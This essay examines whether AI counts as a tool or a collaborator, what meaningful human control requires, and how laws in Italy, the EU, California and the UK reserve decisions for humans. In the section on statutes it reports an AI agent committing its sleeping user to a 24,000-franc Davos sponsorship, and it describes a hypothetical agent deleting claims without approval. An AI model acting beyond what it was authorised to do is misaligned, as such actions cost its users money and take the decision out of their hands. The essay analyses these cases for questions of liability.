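Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, makes a different objection. To collaborate is literally to labour together, and he argues that much of the labour an AI system contributes comes from people who label training data, often for low pay in poorer countries. He cites a *Time* investigation, which found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful text for ChatGPT's toxicity filters. In his view, what people call human-AI collaboration is human-human collaboration at a distance, and crediting the machine as a collaborator takes credit away from these workers.

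Sarkar anticipates the reply that some systems need little hand-labelled data. A program can learn a game by playing against itself, and computer graphics can supply artificial training images. He answers that these methods suit only certain problems, and that the text and pictures developers collect from the internet are also people's work, sometimes used without their consent.

Sarkar's evidence supports a complaint about pay and credit better than it supports calling AI a "tool". He says the ordinary "tool" model credits the toolmaker and the user, while AI also involves data labellers. "Tool" therefore leaves out the labellers just as "collaborator" does. Sarkar concedes that new terminology will not solve the problems he describes, and that people adopted the collaboration metaphor with good intentions, as an alternative to AI replacing workers. A law meant to help data labellers would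 need rules on their pay and conditions, whatever term it used for the software.

The objection about responsibility is more directly relevant to regulation. If an official says that she and the software reached a decision together, a claimant may find it harder to see whom to blame. But examining the person and the system together can reveal faults that neither shows alone. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that individually ethical actions can have bad results in combination, especially when the design doesn't let each party monitor the other. An investigator can look for such failures without holding the software responsible.

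### AI as a partner in its own right

A few writers reject the assumption that AI must remain a tool. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, by Zeng Yi, Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang of China's Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, describes a future society with AI systems as members. Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also contributed to China's 2019 governance principles.

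The drafters agree with the sceptics about most current AI, which they class as lifeless information-processing tools. They make an exception for future artificial general intelligence, which would match people in all cognitive abilities, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. The drafters regard both as living, and want developers to give them consciousness, emotion, empathy and altruism so that they become "relatively safer" partners. These systems would have to obey the law and avoid harming people. In return, people would respect the systems' privacy and dignity, and would not threaten their survival as a group for humanity's benefit, except in the face of an extreme existential risk.

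This would answer the objection that AI systems cannot make commitments only if such systems came to exist and had the inner lives that the drafters describe. The text defines advanced AI as living but does not argue that human-level ability brings consciousness. This view of AI also conflicts with the claim that humans should make the final decision, because people and AI systems would reconcile clashing interests through empathy and altruism, and both would take part in writing society's rules. Someone who accepted Zeng's view of advanced AI would have a reason to share power with it, and would need some other argument for leaving the final decision to humans.

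### A painted house, a spellchecker and a coding agent

Bratman also uses the example of two people painting a house together. Suppose Ana scrapes off the old paint and Ben then applies the new. When rain delays Ana, Ben moves indoors and paints the window frames. They steady the ladder for each other. They share a goal even if Ana wants a prettier house and Ben wants to sell it. If Ben walks off on the second day, Ana can complain to him and, if they had a contract, sue him. Ana and Ben are collaborating under every account considered here.

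A spellchecker fails almost every test of a collaborator. It reacts when a writer types "recieve", but it has no plan for the letter and no commitment to helping finish it. In Yao's terms it is a pure tool, because the user gives it a specific input, receives a limited output and decides what to do with it. Some definitions of collaboration are much looser. *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, a review of AI in clinical decisions, defines collaboration as successful interaction with an adaptive AI-enabled system. An AI spellchecker that learns the drug names a doctor uses could qualify, so this definition does little to help decide whether AI is more than a tool.

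A coding agent is harder to classify. Suppose a developer at the benefits office asks one to add a feature that lets claimants save a half-finished form. The agent asks how long to keep the drafts, and she says 30 days. It starts work, finds an existing rule that deletes unfinished forms after 14 days, and stops to ask which limit should apply. She switches to 14, and the agent revises the rest of its plan.

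The developer and the agent have responded to each other and their plans fit together, so the functional account covers much of what happened. But the agent persists because of its design and instructions, and it loses nothing if the project fails. Their work may also lack the openness that Bratman describes, because the developer may not know what the agent is doing between its questions. If claimants lose their forms, the developer's manager can discipline her and the office can complain to the supplier, but neither can hold the agent to account. Calling the agent a "collaborator" recognizes its part in the planning, which "tool" leaves out, but also suggests that it could share the blame.

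Yao classifies this as joint planning, in which the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the steps. The label applies to stages of the work, not to the agent. If the same agent deleted old claims without asking, to free up storage, that stage would be "autonomous drift", Yao's term for action that departs from the plan the user approved.

### "Collaborator" and "tool" in a statute

Suppose a statute required an officer to decide each benefit claim "in collaboration with" an AI system. A claimant might challenge a refusal by arguing that the officer never consulted the software. The office might say that the software shared in the decision. If the statute instead allowed the officer to use the system "as a tool", consulting it would be optional and the decision would be hers alone. Under either wording, the statute would still have to specify whether the officer, the office or the software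 company pays for a wrongful refusal.

Calling an AI system a tool can also mislead a court. Under one common theory, AI merely carries out the user's will, so the user is fully responsible. Yao tests this theory on an incident the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay. After the organisers threatened to bar him, he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

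Yao proposes that a court use the interaction log to determine whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman had accepted or a route the agent chose and never showed him. The court could then apply existing law. Ordinary product-liability law would cover pure tools, and the rules on independent contractors and professional advice would cover joint planning. For drift, Yao draws on strict product liability and the rules about employees who depart from their assigned work. Yao does not claim that AI systems are co-agents in the full moral or legal sense.

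The enacted laws most relevant to this dispute do not make an AI system jointly responsible. California's AB 316 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomous operation as a standalone defence. A benefits office in California could not defeat a claim with that argument alone, whether its managers called the software a tool or a colleague. The EU AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers, and its definition of an AI system does not call it a tool or a colleague. A legislature that wanted the system itself to share liability would have to give it the kind of legal personality that UNESCO's member states rejected, and probably assets from which to pay damages.

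## What meaningful human control requires

If an AI system cannot be held responsible for wrongly refusing someone benefits or causing a fatal crash, people must be. But it is fair to blame a person only if they had some control over what happened, and signing a form or sitting behind a steering wheel does not prove that they did. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for control sufficient to justify that blame. Campaigners introduced the term for weapons, and philosophers later developed it into two conditions that also apply to cars and benefits software.

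### Origins in the debate on autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it uses its sensors and stored characteristics of a target to select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. A month later, in *Killer Robots* (2013), the campaign group Article 36 compared this promise with a 2011 doctrine note from the defence ministry. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", which the ministry considered lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. The promise and the note could both be true if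 "control" is read loosely, because somebody always sets some limits to a weapon's mission. Article 36 therefore asked the government to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks.

The group named three minimum requirements. First, the operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons the system proposed a particular target, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a fresh assessment. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button when a computer prompts it.

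These requirements reflect a view about the law on civilian harm. A commander must not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no formula determines what counts as excessive. The ministry treated this as a hard problem that artificial intelligence might solve in less than 15 years. Article 36 saw it as a moral judgment that the law requires people to make, so better software would not remove the objection.

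The US Department of Defense had already chosen a different standard in Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Suppose a commander launches a weapon that spends two hours searching an area for enemy radar stations and attacks any it finds. She exercises judgment when she chooses the weapon, the area and the time, and the department could consider that appropriate if no civilians are near. Article 36 would ask whether each attack needed its own assessment. If it did, the commander's decision at launch would not be enough.

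*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the United States criticises "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The criticism is fair, but "appropriate" is hardly more exact, and neither is Britain's later formula, "context-appropriate human involvement". In UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, campaigners criticised that formula for its lack of detail. Even supporters of meaningful human control soon used the term in different ways. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, reports that the term spread without the words "over individual attacks". Some speakers meant control over a weapon system as a whole, and others over its critical functions, such as selecting a target.

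### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's November 2026 review conference did not agree to negotiate binding rules. Around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

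Instead, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN committee had supported a call for negotiations a month earlier.

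The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specific to them yet requires human control in any of the senses above. Negotiators may not need to agree on what "meaningful human control" means before they write a treaty. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A treaty could do this by listing types of weapon and limits on their use.

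### Guidance control

Designers need to know what to build, not only which weapons are banned. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, offered them a general account of meaningful human control. They started from a theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions.

In that theory, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, a responsible person has "guidance control" over what she does. The mechanism that leads to her action, such as ordinary deliberation, must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it enables her to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble in the street may recognise a strong reason to help, but be unable to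 act on it because his phobia keeps him in the house.

The decision-making mechanism must also be the person's own, meaning that she has taken responsibility for it. She must believe, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that method and cannot later use it as an excuse. A victim of brainwashing does not meet this condition, though he may respond to reasons quite flexibly, because the reasons are someone else's.

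Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility was about a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it by treating a machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and ask what would make the combination of people and machine responsive to reasons and somebody's own. They can do this because the theory is compatibilist, meaning it allows for responsibility even if every action has ordinary causes. On this view, whether people remain responsible for a decision handed to a machine depends on how they and the machine are connected. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causes, handing any decision to a machine might end it.

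### Tracking

The counterpart of responsiveness to reasons is called tracking. A system under meaningful human control must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software lie between a person and the final effect. The word comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if their belief would change with the facts. For the benefits software, tracking the facts means that two conditional statements are true:

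- If a claimant were not entitled to the money, the software would not classify her as entitled.
- If she were entitled, the software would classify her as entitled.

Both statements concern what the software would do across a range of possible claims, so a good record does not establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, most past claimants who attached a handwritten letter may have had weak claims, and the software may have learned to refuse any file with a letter. It could be right about 950 claims in 1,000 and still not be tracking entitlement. A tester could check for this by adding a letter to a sound claim and running it again.

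The system must respond to people's reasons as well as to the facts. If the legislature decides that carers deserve more generous treatment, the system's recommendations on carers' claims have to change too. It need not be perfectly reliable, and a system that works with probabilities can qualify. Somebody has to decide how responsive a system must be, and the threshold should be higher for a care robot that detects signs of distress than for a robot in a shop.

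The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be. They may belong to a designer or a legislator instead of the operator, so a self-driving car can be under meaningful human control when it refuses to break the speed limit for an impatient passenger. The reasons may also be bad. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's cases, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she is clearly to blame, so the attack is under meaningful human control even though it is unlawful. Similarly, a minister who wanted sick people's claims to fail could have full control over software that refused them. The philosophers consider meaningful human control necessary for the acceptable use of such systems, but it does not make the use good.

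### Tracing

Tracing, the counterpart of ownership, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, given her role. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but her responsibility traces back to her decision to drink when she knew she would be driving.

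Tracing can fail even if nobody is careless or malicious, because knowledge and responsibility may belong to different people. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because she lacks training. Neither meets both parts of the condition. The benefits office has the same problem if the software company knows that the program handles self-employed people badly, but the head of the office, who would answer for the refusals, does not.

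Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to identify someone able and motivated to prevent an accident, not only someone to blame afterwards. Formally assigning responsibility is not enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, how likely an enemy is to take over its software, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. A general with the duty to consider all this may still lack the training to do it. Designers are also responsible for not making such checks impossible or unduly difficult.

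### Pressing a button and having control

Suppose the officer in the benefits office sees only a name, the word "refuse" and a button. The software recommends refusing every file that contains a letter, and nobody at the office or the software company knows this. No refusal takes effect until the officer presses the button, so she is a human in the loop and a cause of every refusal. But nobody has meaningful control over the month's decisions, because the software's recommendations don't depend on whether applicants are entitled to benefits, and nobody understands what it is doing.

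Now suppose the head of the office restricts the software to renewing housing claims where official records show that rent and income have not changed, and has it send every other claim to an officer. Her staff test it on altered files before it goes live. She knows its error rate, accepts that she will answer for its mistakes, and can suspend it if the records become unreliable. The renewals go out overnight with no one watching or approving them, but the software still responds to the office's reasons, and what it does can be traced back to her.

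Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, two critics of autonomous weapons, hold that control requires a human operator to make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Mark Roorda, who has written on NATO's procedures for choosing targets, argues that commanders who follow those procedures properly can keep enough control without an operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in space or time, but they reject his assumption that existing procedures will be enough. They also agree with the critics that the weapons of 2018 could not track the relevant reasons on a disorderly battlefield. The head of the benefits office is in a better position than a general because renewals are alike, the records are stable, and her office can correct a wrong payment the following week.

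A safety driver in a self-driving test car can likewise intervene without having control. She is there to take over if the software fails, but if the car warns her half a second before a collision, she may brake too late. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians or cyclists might run in a separate lane closed to them, because designers can achieve tracking by simplifying the surroundings as well as by improving the machine. By contrast with the test car, such a car can be under meaningful control without a driver if someone at the operating company understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it.

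Real cars fall between these cases, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree. They examine a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. The system required the driver to stay alert, and the company argued that he had ignored several warnings to take the wheel. The car would have slowed if he had braked, so it tracked what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call his proximal reasons, which concern the car's next movement. But it did not track his more distal reason, to arrive safely, because it failed to perceive the lorry and had no way to detect his inaction and pull over by itself. Tracing was doubtful too, because he may have had little training for this kind of driving, and the name "autopilot" may have led him to overestimate the car.

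### Too little responsibility or too much

Cases like this led philosophers to describe a "responsibility gap". In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and users of learning machines cannot always predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If one committed a war crime, he argued, it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for a choice neither had made, and pointless to punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war.

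The responsibility gap differs between kinds of responsibility. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses an imaginary personnel manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to believe it is not. Three kinds of responsibility for the discrimination seem to be missing. Herbert isn't to blame for it, since he could not have known about it. He cannot explain it, because the software gives no reasons, and the discrimination does not express his values.

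But Herbert is only one of the people involved. Others built the software, accredited it, or bought it without asking for reasons. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener therefore argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, and that the difficulty is how to deal in practice with so many people who are responsible for the harm. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, also deny that advanced technology is the source of the problem, and attribute it to how people think about responsibility.

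Kiener's view fits the benefits office well, because the company that kept quiet about the fault, the head who never asked and the officer who signed unread files all did something wrong. It fits less well where everyone took reasonable care and the system still did something nobody could have foreseen. And to a claimant, an abundance of responsibility can feel much like a gap if each party blames the others. But believing in a gap is a reason to ban a system or redesign it until a person can control it, while believing in abundance is a reason to write rules that divide the blame and the costs.

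The law can close part of the gap without settling this dispute. Strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection, so a court can order a company to pay even if nobody there foresaw the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and a real opportunity to act differently. A legislature can therefore guarantee compensation for people harmed by an uncontrolled system, but imprisoning an operator who had no control would still be unfair.

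### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the person nearest to the accident may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had only limited control over the system bears the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

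Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how a company can produce this result through its terms and conditions. A manufacturer that knows the limits of its driving system, and knows that people struggle to stay alert when they have nothing to do, can require customers to accept all responsibility for accidents. The driver then knows that she is responsible but misjudges what the car can do. Tracing also fails in this way, so a contract that appears to settle responsibility can be evidence that nobody had meaningful control.

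In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. US crash investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that the company supervised its safety drivers poorly. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

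This case is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because the driver could have watched the road and might have been able to stop the car. But she was the only person convicted of a crime, although her employer had made the decisions about software and staffing. Kozlovski points out that tracing requires more than declaring the safety driver or an engineer responsible. That person needs suitable training and a system that makes it technically possible to act on the responsibility.

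The benefits officer could easily end up in the same position, because she signed every refusal letter. If a newspaper discovered the letters, the office could discipline her and keep the software, and the next officer would have no more control than she had.

### When reasons conflict or run out

Tracking assumes that the relevant reasons favor one course of action, but they may conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose arranging reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, with a driver's intention to turn right at one end and the norms of society at the other. They suggest that the car should follow a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy takes the wheel because she feels like driving. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control because her wish to drive now conflicts with safety.

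Kozlovski raises a harder problem, which he calls reasons underdetermination. Sometimes the reasons for two options make neither one better, but don't make them equally good either. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between a lifelong career in law and one as a clarinettist. More information may not help her, and tossing a coin would seem odd, though it would not if she were choosing between two identical tins of soup. In Kozlovski's own example, a commander facing a mutiny over unpaid wages could negotiate or punish the mutineers. Kozlovski considers it absurd to give each reason a precise weight and calculate the best response. If such cases are common, a system cannot always do what the reasons require, because the reasons sometimes do not require any one option.

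Kozlovski considers the proximity scale better than two other proposals for tracking, but argues that it still does not solve this problem because it seems to need a common unit for measuring reasons, which may not exist. This criticism is only partly convincing. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons on the scale matters, and that this depends on how closely a reason influences the system's behaviour, not on how important it is. They can therefore rank Lucy's wish to drive against her safety without measuring either. But the scale does not help when two reasons are equally distal. For example, a benefits office with one emergency grant left may have to choose between the claimant in the deepest debt and the one who has waited longest, and both reasons for priority come from the same statute.

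One reply is to make the standard more precise. The office could define "greatest need" as the largest debt relative to income, which the software could then track. The definition is partly arbitrary, since another would have been just as reasonable, but people chose it and can defend or change it. Another reply draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that a person facing such a choice can give herself a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, there is a case for leaving these choices to people, who can stand behind a commitment afterwards.

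Some theorists would have AI systems make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle a case. Kozlovski objects that a system that did this often would be of little use. In the benefits office, the effect depends on how many claims are of this kind. If 50 of the 1,000 monthly claims are, and the software handles the rest, the officer can spend 2.8 hours of her 140-hour month on each. If 600 are, she has 14 minutes for each and may start to accept whatever the software would have suggested.

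These replies keep tracking in a weaker form. The system must stay within the options that the reasons allow, and a person must choose how it decides between them. Tracing then becomes more demanding, because the person who answers for the result must know that there was a choice. Kozlovski imagines a doctor whose software recommends giving an organ to patient A when there were equally respectable reasons to give it to patient B. If the software cites only A's age, the doctor cannot justify the decision to B's family. To do so, she would need to know which trade-offs the designers built in and that they could reasonably have chosen others.

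## Decisions that the law keeps for humans

Legislators have two main ways to keep people involved in decisions. They can reserve a decision for a person while allowing an AI system to help. Or they can let the organisation choose whether a person or software decides, and attach legal consequences to that choice, for example by giving a claimant extra rights if software alone decided her case. Courts then have to work out whether a person was really involved. The same problem arises with reserved decisions when the person signs whatever the software recommends.

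### Italy's reserved work

Alongside the EU's AI Act, Italy has its own AI law, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (official text, Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025), which has been in force since 10 October 2025. It has separate rules for professionals, doctors, officials and judges, and each reserves something slightly different for humans.

Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", such as law, accountancy and engineering. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and support activities ("attività strumentali e di supporto", as reproduced by Finanza e Fisco), and the intellectual work that the client is paying for must predominate. They must also tell the client which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

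The article does not explain how to measure whether human work prevails. Suppose an accountant lets software sort 3,000 invoices in two minutes and then spends an hour on four doubtful deductions. The accountant handled very few of the items but made the judgments the client wanted. Counting judgments seems closer to the purpose of the rule, though a client who paid mainly for sorting might disagree. Fabiano (2025), in *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*, relates the article to more than half a century of change in how professionals work and warns that the special nature of their services makes it delicate to apply.

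In health care, Article 7 allows AI systems to support prevention, diagnosis, treatment and the choice of therapy, but it "always" leaves the decision to medical practitioners and gives patients a right to know that AI is in use. FNOMCeO, Italy's federation of medical associations, circulated the provision to its local presidents in *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), under the heading "medical act". Unlike Article 13, this rule does not depend on how much of the work the software does, so a program could read every scan in a hospital as long as a doctor decided what to do about each patient.

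The rule for courts is the most detailed. Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and issuing judgments and orders. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services and for administrative work. Software may therefore schedule a hearing but not decide whether a witness is credible. A summary of the witness's statement is harder to classify. If the program leaves out the sentence in which she contradicts herself, a judge relying on the summary still evaluates the evidence, but without knowing about the contradiction.

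Article 14, on public administration, would apply to the benefits office if it were in Italy. Officials may use AI to work faster and improve services, provided that people can find out how it works and trace its use. Officials must use it as a supporting tool, with respect for the "autonomy and decision-making power" of the person, who remains "the only one responsible" for the measures and proceedings in which the office used it.

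This sentence joins the authority claim and the responsibility claim awkwardly. An officer who signs 1,000 recommendations a month has formal power to decide, and the law makes a person solely responsible whether or not she could use that power. Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes this position well. The sentence concerns administrative measures, so it need not free a software supplier from contractual liability, but it gives the office little reason to ask whether the supplier was at fault.

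*In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*, a summary by the Sondrio bar association (Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio), says that, under Article 3(5), the Italian law adds no obligations to those in European law. That is hard to reconcile with the professional's duty to inform clients, which the AI Act does not contain. Reading Article 3(5) as ruling out only new requirements for AI systems and models themselves fits the rest of the law better.

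### Closing a courier's account

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 reserves some decisions for humans because a worker can lose her income overnight if a platform deactivates her account. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people. Under Article 10, any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's contract or account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being".

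If delivery software flags a courier for being late on four Friday nights, a person must still decide whether to close his account. The rule also covers decisions of equivalent detriment. Otherwise, a platform could leave the account open but send him no orders. The directive also requires platforms to give overseers the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and to protect them from dismissal for doing so. The courier can ask for a review and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks. These duties make it harder for a platform to satisfy the rule by having a clerk approve every automated decision without examining it.

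Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported for EUobserver the next day that all but four had missed the deadline. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) relays the names of the four, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. A few days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) had counted only three states that had written the directive into law, the same list without Lithuania, and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft.

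A courier in Berlin cannot rely on the rule reserving this decision for a human until Germany adopts it, because a directive does not normally create duties for private companies without national law. The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against late governments, which may end in fines, but this does not reopen the courier's account. For now, his best argument is the general rule on automated decisions in EU data protection law, which depends on whether a person was really involved.

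Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk that the Czech government, when it transposes the directive, will use it as a "Trojan horse" to weaken labour law in other sectors, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), which relays the EUobserver report.

### California's "No Robo Bosses Act"

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). One of them, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027 and limits the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, wants AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans", according to a California State Senate press release.

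SB 947 combines the two techniques. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer "shall not rely solely" on an automated decision system when disciplining or dismissing someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

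Corroborating a conclusion means finding support for it, which is less than deciding the case afresh. The statute lets the reviewer use personnel files, colleagues' reviews, witness interviews or the data used to produce the output, and it does not rank these sources. Suppose warehouse software marks a packer as slow because her scanner kept losing its connection. A reviewer who checks only the scanner log will find the same long gaps and may believe that he has confirmed the result, whereas asking the packer's supervisor would reveal the connection problem.

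The law was stricter in draft. An Assembly analysis from the California Legislature describes a version that required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) also includes a version that required a written notice whenever a system assisted a decision, whereas the final law requires one only if the employer relied primarily on the system. The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the vetoed bill also covered independent contractors and most other employment decisions, including hiring and promotion. HR Dive reported Newsom's objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used even "the most innocuous tools".

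The law does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for a decision, the employer must show that it did not primarily rely on the system, or that it carried out the review and gave the notice. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

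California's AB 1979 similarly bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. The rule is close to Italy's Article 7.

### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, uses the second technique. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of housing benefit clearly counts as significant.

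The right has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would normally depend on the third exception, so it could not decide claims by software alone unless a law authorised it to.

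For several years lawyers disagreed about whether Article 22 was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. They also disagreed about which company makes the decision when one calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU Court of Justice settled both points in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but the company cited trade secrecy and gave only a general account. It argued that it supplied a number and its customers made the decisions. The Hesse data protection authority took no further action against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

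The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract (quoted in Michalsons). Its reasoning depended on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this practical effect made the score a decision.

The court also warned that accepting SCHUFA's argument would create a "risk of circumventing" Article 22 and a "lacuna in legal protection", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The bank would be the only decision-maker but would not know how the score was calculated, while SCHUFA, which did know, would not have to explain it because it had made no decision. OQ would then have had no way to get the information that the GDPR promises to people subject to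 automated decisions.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that, on the other disputed point, the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if people do not invoke it. The case then went back to the Wiesbaden court, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

EU legislators are revising the GDPR. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), national governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks with the European Parliament will start only after Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament adopt a new text.

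### Defining real involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a literal reading a single click by a person would take a decision outside it. Britain and California have each written a definition meant to prevent that.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The provisions came into force in February 2026.

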